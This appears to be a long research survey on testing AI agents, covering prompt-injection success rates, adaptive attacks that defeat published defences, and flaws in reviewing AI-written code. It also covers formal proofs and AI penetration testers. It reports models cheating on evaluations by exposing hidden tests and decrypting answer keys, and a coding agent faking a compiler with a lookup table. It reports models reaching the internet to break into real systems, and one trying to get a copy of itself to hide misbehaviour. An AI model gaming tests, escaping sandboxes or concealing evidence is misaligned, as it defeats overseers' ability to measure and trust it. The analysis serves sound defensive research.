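After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with limited time may learn more from attacks that beat a strong model than from many that beat only weaker ones.

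### From one attempt to many

An attack success rate describes one attempt, and an attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 50% after 139. At 8.5% per attempt, it is 59% after 10. Even a low success rate per attempt may therefore leave an agent that reads thousands of messages a day poorly protected.

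The formula's accuracy depends on its assumption of independence, which several tests let us check. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported figures for two later models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Actual result |
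|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimated the success rate every time, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack always works in half of the scenarios and never works in the other half, it succeeds in 50% of them after one attempt and still only 50% after a hundred. Whenever the probability of success varies between scenarios, putting the average into the formula gives too high a result, and the error can be large when there are many attempts.

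Other departures from independence raise the risk. A person who watches an attack fail can change it, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. In the 2026 competition, successes against some models climbed faster once somebody found a reusable approach that worked. An attacker may also send the same email to a thousand people whose agents run on the same model. These attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so most such campaigns might achieve nothing while one compromises hundreds of accounts. But a company that monitors its service may notice repeated attacks and block the sender. The formula is a useful warning about small rates, but a tester who wants the rate for 100 attempts should measure it by making that many.

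The rate also depends on which attacks the testers use, so no single test gives a model's "true" rate. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the competition, where many attempts were experiments by people still learning. Its rate was 2.5% against the 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% in the results The Decoder reported, which used attacks described as very strong.

An average success rate can also hide differences in how much harm each attack does. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program and stealing the user's largest files. Running the program was dangerous and also among the easier tasks for an attacker. Stealing the files worked less often, but CAISI argues that such a damaging attack should be taken seriously even if it rarely succeeds.

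### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many developers test a defence with a fixed collection of known attacks, which takes little effort and lets them compare models. But a real attacker can study the defence and design something new. CAISI measured the difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model using some of the user tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in the simulated travel, chat and banking environments, which it wasn't designed for.

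Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some protect against indirect prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

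The researchers did not invent a fundamentally new kind of attack. Their automated attacks, some of which used an AI model to write the text, repeatedly proposed candidates, measured how close each came to succeeding, and improved the best ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

Some of the defences rearrange the agent's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to remind the model of it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The successful attacks often presented the malicious action as a step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of the task did not help.

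Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks, but the attack success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%. A third approach puts a separate AI model in front of the agent to detect planted instructions. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%.

MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent twice, and on the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions on both runs, the planted text must have caused them. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. When they included that information, the search soon produced planted instructions that applied only on the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

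One objection is that the tests favoured the attackers, who could use as much computing power as they liked and, when attacking detectors, could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker normally can't. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence should not depend on the attacker lacking computing power or information. Their human participants had much less information and still beat every defence they faced. In a subset of cases where both were tried, people succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, although this compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people.

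They also checked every successful attack by hand, because an attack can fool an automatic judge as well as the target. This calls for some caution about the 2026 competition, where an AI model decided whether an attack had stayed hidden.

### Defences since 2025

The newest models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) come from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed reports that the benchmark replaced one based on the 2025 competition, on which Claude models had scored nearly perfectly. Two months after Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus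 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model Anthropic compared, so resisting planted instructions is separate from refusing harmful work.

These results still cover only a fixed collection of attacks. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks that targeted their own models, and developers can train against them. That is a good use of the data, but it makes a low score on similar attacks weaker evidence of how a model would handle new ones.

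Another approach is to protect the agent with software outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes two such layers in Anthropic's products. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. With both switched on, attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Without them, their success rate was 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

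Zero out of 129 is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers do not choose at random, however, and Anthropic was testing its own product. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, a convincing test would need skilled outsiders who know how both layers work and have plenty of time to get past them.

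Results for other developers are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks through the chat window but did worse against those through tools and outside content. VentureBeat compared what three developers had published about earlier models. OpenAI did not show how the attack success rate for GPT-5.2 changed with repeated attempts, and Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors without giving absolute rates.

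### Combining software flaws with planted text

Agents also have ordinary software bugs. CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent showed how these bugs can combine with weaknesses specific to AI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product could use a remote web browser, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive.

CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team understand how the parts fitted together, and then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the team found two conventional security flaws. At first the team thought other protections would stop attackers from using them, but it then found that an indirect prompt injection could get the agent to help bypass those protections.

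The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Separate tests could easily have missed this. A software security specialist might have judged the two flaws harmless, and a benchmark such as AgentDojo uses simulated tools, so it does not contain the real product's bugs. CAISI's team included people from both software security and AI security, and they also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

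### Targets that cheat

Besides being attacked, a capable agent can interfere with the test itself. In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

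METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

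There is no fully reliable way to score a task on which a model cheated. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model it tested was not far ahead of others, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. When cheating undermines an outside test, the evaluator may therefore end up depending more on the developer.

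Testers can make cheating harder. LSCBench, for example, grades only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot use an early submission to learn about the hidden tests. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. But a more capable agent can find loopholes that the testers overlooked, sometimes with consequences outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which the company's models reached the internet during security tests and broke into real organisations' systems.

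METR's difficulties have continued with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Targets that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test can look for the answers. This happened when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, the model reached the answer improperly on 11 questions. In nine, it came across leaked answers online. In the other two, it had not been told which benchmark it was taking, but it guessed from the oddly specific wording that the question came from a test, worked out which test, then found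 the encrypted answers and decrypted them.

When Anthropic reran the 11 questions with the leaks blocked, the model still got eight right, and the published score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The problem was easy to confirm because the model's searches were on record.

Test recognition would be harder to detect if it changed an agent's behaviour without leaving such a trail. An agent that suspects a test might resist a planted instruction that it would follow in a real inbox, and the attack success rate would then be too low. The rate could also be too high, because believing that nothing is real may make an agent less careful. The most widely successful kind of attack in the 2026 competition told agents that they were inside a simulation, and versions of it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

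How often models recognise that they are being tested remains uncertain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because it might be more honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR says pre-release testing cannot show which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

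## Why authors and testers miss the same flaws

A coding agent can earn a misleading test score without cheating or noticing that it is being tested. If it can see the tests, it may write code that fits them and does little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measured how far a program's score on visible tests can differ from how well it works.

### Code that fits the visible tests

SpecBench has 30 systems-programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests that it can run while it works. Another 93 or so hidden tests then grade the result.

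Each visible test covers one feature, and the hidden tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran on, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap tended to grow with program size. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some tasks over 25,000 lines.

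One task was to write a C compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up each program in the table and returned the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search program managing the agent's attempts kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

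Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never built the parts that the features needed to share. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as "reward hacking", which seems too broad, because combining features is harder than writing them separately and an honest attempt could easily produce the same gap. In either case, the developer sees a program that passes every visible test.

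Showing the agents harder tests gave mixed results. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used GCC's collection of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. GCC's collection checks that valid programs run correctly, so a compiler could pass it without rejecting anything. The compiler therefore had the same gap as the tests, even though they did not come from the model that wrote it.

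### What a second check is worth

A tester is useful insofar as it catches what the author missed. Suppose the author misses a flaw with probability *a* and the tester misses it with probability *b*. If the two are independent, both miss it with probability *ab*. More generally, the probability is

*ab* + *r* · √(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*))

where *r* is the correlation between the two misses. This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and *r* measures how far the chance of a joint miss exceeds *ab*, in units of that product.

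Here is what happens when the author and the tester each miss 30% of flaws:

| Correlation (*r*) | Both miss the flaw | Share of the author's missed flaws that the tester catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes this tester half as useful, and it can also cancel out a large advantage in skill. A tester that misses only 10% of flaws but has a correlation of 0.5 with the author lets 9.9% through, which is more than the 9% let through by an independent tester that misses 30%.

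An author and a tester with nothing in common can still tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to notice than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to notice and each party misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each party misses 50%. Each party misses 30% of flaws overall. Both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between their misses. Shared training, a shared specification or a shared conversation can add to this correlation.

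### One specification, many programs

Engineers have known about this problem for decades from N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails rarely and independently, two out of three will almost never be wrong at once.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, they had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program takes points from a radar screen, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The versions failed together significantly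 more often than independence predicts. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometry.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification and the same number of test cases. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 test cases, and 27 of those 48 then handled all one million inputs correctly.

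The other programs often failed together. At least two of them failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how similar most of the programs were, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected number. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, at least two failed on 419 inputs, compared with 4.91 expected. Using a different agent did not reliably prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

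Most of the joint failures came from one mistake about circles. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points and checked its size. But if the points lie almost in a line, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller one could contain them all. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. This part seems hard rather than ambiguous, since the specification is clear enough about what must fit inside the circle.

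Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. Without the one very poor program, the other 47 average about 173 failures each, so much of the gain comes from outvoting that program. About 68% of the groups made no errors. The rest averaged about 416 failures each, presumably because two of their three members had made the mistake about circles. Voting protects well against one bad program, but not against an error that the majority shares. The experiment also used only one specification, a famous one that may have been in the models' training data.

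### How much of the gain survives

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used a wider range of problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and kept the solutions that passed three basic tests. They then compared the benefit of voting with what it would have been if the solutions had failed independently.

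Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Those gains are 0.43 and 0.44 of what independence would have given. What the programs had in common made a large difference:

| What the three programs share | Share of the possible gain | Share when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| The same programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| The same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

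Asking one model the same question in three different ways therefore adds little. When different models are combined, the gain depends on which ones are chosen. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved the largest share of the possible gain, 0.59, while some pairs of weak models achieved almost none. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair, which included it, reached 0.97.

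Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying error, so test results can make programs look more diverse than they are.

The models in this study were mostly small or already old, so the figures for today's best models could be quite different. The calculation of the ideal gain also assumes that all the tests are equally hard, so some of the shortfall may reflect hard tests rather than similarity between the models. Contest problems are clearer than most real work. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes their results a best case, since an ambiguous specification gives programs another way to fail together.

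### From programs to testers

The studies so far compare programs with other programs, but a tester's job is easier in one respect. A majority vote among three programs needs two of them to be correct, while a single working attack proves that a flaw exists, even if every other tester missed it. The 0.43 figure therefore doesn't estimate how much a second tester adds.

The causes of joint failure do apply to authors and testers. If both read the same specification, they can misunderstand it in the same way, and they are also likely to make mistakes on the same unusual inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on tests at the limits of what a program must accept, which is where attackers concentrate.

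Security flaws seem to follow the same pattern. All six models in LSCBench failed on the same 56% of tasks, compared with about 24% expected if their failures were independent. Because of this overlap, it is also risky to conclude that few flaws remain when two testers keep reporting the same ones.

### Models that review their own code

Models used to be poor judges of code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, compared eight GPT-4-era models, and the best accepted half of the incorrect Java functions as correct. Newer models do far better, but their judgement can still depend on where they first encountered the code.

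Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this in ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch (a small change to fix a bug) and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. It gave the rating either in the same conversation or in a new one, where the researchers presented the patch as something to assess. The project's own tests then showed which patches worked.

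The model's ratings scored 0.99 at separating working patches from broken ones when it rated them in a new conversation, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch later in the conversation where it wrote it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In those two cases, the models mainly erred by rating their own broken patches too highly.

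The effect was larger in a security experiment. Comments hidden in a project's files led models to write insecure code, and the researchers then asked the same models whether to approve it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch if it had just written the patch in the same conversation.

A model changed its ratings very little when told in a new conversation that it had written the code. Giving it more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was much weaker when the conversation contained another model's code, presented as the reviewer's own. A company that tests its reviewing model on a fixed collection of other people's code could therefore overestimate how well the model will check its own work.

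Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the effect in a long working session could be larger or smaller. But an easy remedy is to give the code to the reviewer in a new conversation. The high score there also suggests that self-review can work quite well, at least for bugs that a project's tests would catch. It is weaker evidence about flaws that the model does not recognise as flaws.

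Self-criticism during the work is less promising. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics chips. Whenever the visible score improved, a model checked the history of attempts for signs that the agent was exploiting the test. This reduced the share of runs that improved the visible score without improving real performance from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

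### Fresh sessions and different models

Two papers by Song Tae-Eun test a fresh session and a different model as reviewers. Both use the same 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The scores below combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one.

In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% when it reviewed the material in a fresh session. It scored 21.7% on a second review in the original session, a statistically significant difference, but 27.1% on a single review in the original session, which was not significantly different from the fresh session. The paper's first version reported that the fresh session had a clear advantage over both. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that most of the text in one batch of reviews also appeared in the script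 that saved the results, so nobody could confirm that it was real model output.

The later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), appeared in October. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This looks like good evidence for using a different model, but the two models' misses were still correlated, at about 0.31 by the formula above.

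However, the evidence is weak, for several reasons:

- GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant.
- Claude's reviews exist only as summaries without the original output, and they include the batch that Song had to exclude.
- A program decided which reports matched which errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could give credit for naming the right line without describing the error.
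- The planted errors were described in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program matched keywords, so it may have given Claude too little credit.
- One model wrote all the material, and only ten of the 30 pieces were code. On those ten, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

Song acknowledges most of these problems, and the result may still be right. It agrees with Nogueira and colleagues, who found from much more data that different models fail together less often. A different reviewer also makes its own mistakes. Song estimates that about 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, as when a model reported that a real tool did not exist.

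It is unclear whether the problem will shrink as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. But Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Song, studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. They mostly used multiple-choice questions, so their result may not apply to code.

### Choosing tests and testers

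SpecBench gives good reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent that writes the code. A few hidden tests would have exposed the lookup table. Hidden tests need to check behavior that the visible ones don't, including inputs that the program should reject and combinations of features. The hidden tests should also run only after the agent has finished, as LSCBench's do.

It also makes sense to write the tests before the code, or at least without looking at it. Someone who tests finished code can easily just confirm what it already does. Kimi-K3's own tests for the YAML importer, for example, never included a malicious archive. None of these studies compared tests written before the code with tests written afterwards, so this advice rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Separate tests also need controls like LSCBench's empty submission. In an older benchmark, Crupi and colleagues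 found nine Java problems for which an empty function passed every test.

The reviewer needs at least a fresh session, and a different model is probably better. A different prompt or programming language is a poor substitute. But a team should not choose a weak model merely because it is different. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The most useful measure of a reviewer is how many of the author's mistakes it catches, which a team can estimate by trying several reviewers on known flaws.

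A new reviewer who relies on the same description of the task may still repeat the author's misunderstanding. It helps to check the program against, for example, an older one that does the same job or a rule that any correct answer must obey. In the circle problem, one such rule is that adding a point directly between two others never requires a larger circle. A program that uses the circle through all three points breaks this rule.

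Testers can check rules like this on thousands of generated inputs, a method called property-based testing. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out suitable rules for a piece of software and looks for inputs that break them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages. However, the agent can infer a wrong rule, and Maaz and colleagues did extensive checking by hand before reporting bugs to the developers.

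### Proof as a different kind of check

A mathematical proof can show more than any number of tests because it covers every input that meets its conditions. To prove something about a program, someone first writes a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. An AI model can then write the proof, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step.

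Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing machine-checked proofs suits AI models well. It does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small, verified program that shares no training with the model, so the model's errors about the code cannot affect which proofs it accepts. In that narrow sense, it is a more independent tester than any second model.

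In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported using this method on 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. Because the proofs apply to the compiled machine code, they would also catch errors introduced by the compiler.

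The project found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed, some for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, and generated tests are unlikely to reach that case. Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions correct.

These proofs show that the libraries will not crash, which is far from showing that they are secure. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions named in the proof. The work so far covers only single-threaded programs in a simulated version of Linux. It would not cover two visitors' requests arriving at once, which is how vinext mixed up their logins.

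A proof also does not cover code outside its specification. One example is lean-zip, a program with formally verified file compression and decompression. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes made it crash with a 156-byte file. The file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory. The proofs did not cover the part of the program that reads the listed size.

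If the specification itself is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The cryptography company Succinct had a similar problem when it used Claude to verify the mathematics behind its VEIL design. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the definitions the checker assumes to be correct had made one theorem weaker than intended. Claude had also proved the stronger version, but the checker did not require it. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the definitions and theorems easier for people to review.

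The author's misunderstanding can therefore reappear in the specification, especially if the same model writes both the code and the specification. A proof that the YAML importer correctly reads every ordinary settings file would hold for both the safe version and the version that let attackers create files on the server. To rule out the attack, someone would have to think of it, or at least specify that importing a file must never create anything else. In Anthropic's project, Claude wrote the specifications too, but it based them on existing tests for a simple property that nearly everyone wants. Specifying which users may see which data is much harder, and agents in LSCBench often got that wrong.

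## How an AI system carries out an attack test

Few programs have a formal specification that they could be proved to meet, so testers mostly look for flaws by attacking the program. AI systems now carry out many of these attacks. An AI tester usually combines one or more AI models with a scaffold, a program that gives the models tools, stores their notes and sets their next task.

### Five stages of a test

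Most AI testers do five jobs in roughly this order, going back to earlier ones as they learn more about the target.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the target | The scope, and sometimes the source code | A list of machines, services or functions that an outsider can reach |
| Proposing weaknesses | The map | A list of suspected flaws |
| Trying them | A suspected flaw and a running system | A record of what the tester did and how the target responded |
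| Checking the result | A claimed success and its record | A decision to accept it, reject it or merge it with a duplicate |
| Reporting | The accepted findings | A description, a severity rating and steps to repeat the attack |

Conventional scanning software does much of the mapping, and the model reads the results and decides where to look more closely. Mistakes matter because the tester will never attack a machine or function missing from its map. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that large scans of a live network can also disrupt services that people depend on.

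The model proposes weaknesses by looking for signs of the kinds of flaw it has learned to detect. It can miss a flaw whose signs it doesn't recognise. It can also report a minor flaw and move on before it finds a serious one in the same place.

The attempts often fail between steps. A long attack may need a password from one machine, an open session on another and a route through a third. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of such information between stages. The agent also has to read whatever the target sends back, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's memory and tools need protection as well as its model.

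Checking can mistakenly accept an attack that failed or discard one that worked. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for AI testers, lost points by discarding working attacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted flaw that crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran the attack once discarded a valid result. In another program, five separate flaws caused such similar crashes that some systems treated them as duplicates.

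AI tools seem to have the least trouble with reporting. *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* describes a Pentest-Tools.com survey of 158 security practitioners, in which 62% ranked report quality among the things AI tools already do best. But 87.8% of those who use AI to generate findings said the findings need significant manual validation, so a clear, well-organised report may still describe a flaw that does not exist.

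### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Few studies have compared AI testers with people on a live network. Lin and colleagues did so on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten security professionals each received $2,000 and a student-level account, and were asked to work for at least ten hours. Lin and colleagues also ran six existing agents and their own new system, ARTEMIS, against the same network.

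ARTEMIS has three parts. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and starts a sub-agent with task-specific instructions for each promising lead. The sub-agents carry out the attacks. A triage module then checks that each claimed flaw is in scope, tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. To run for many hours, the system regularly summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and resumes from the summary.

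Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS twice, once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each run lasted 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Every valid finding earned points for its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows the top three places and every agent that found anything.

| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score | Model fees per hour |
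|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | – |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | Not given |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | Not given |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | Not given |

The other three existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network.

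The mixed-model ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends partly on the scoring, which deliberately gave more credit for difficult attacks than an ordinary penetration test would. On severity alone, it scored 54 points, compared with 44 for the winner and 64 for the professional in fourth place. The winner had also studied the university's public systems before the test began.

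On a real network, the scaffold made a large difference to GPT-5's rank, which was seventh in ARTEMIS, 11th in Codex and last in CyAgent. Yet on Cybench, a benchmark of self-contained hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Someone choosing a tester from the Cybench scores could not have foreseen the difference on the real network.

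Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and reported that it had logged in, because the server returned the standard code for success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person would have noticed at once.

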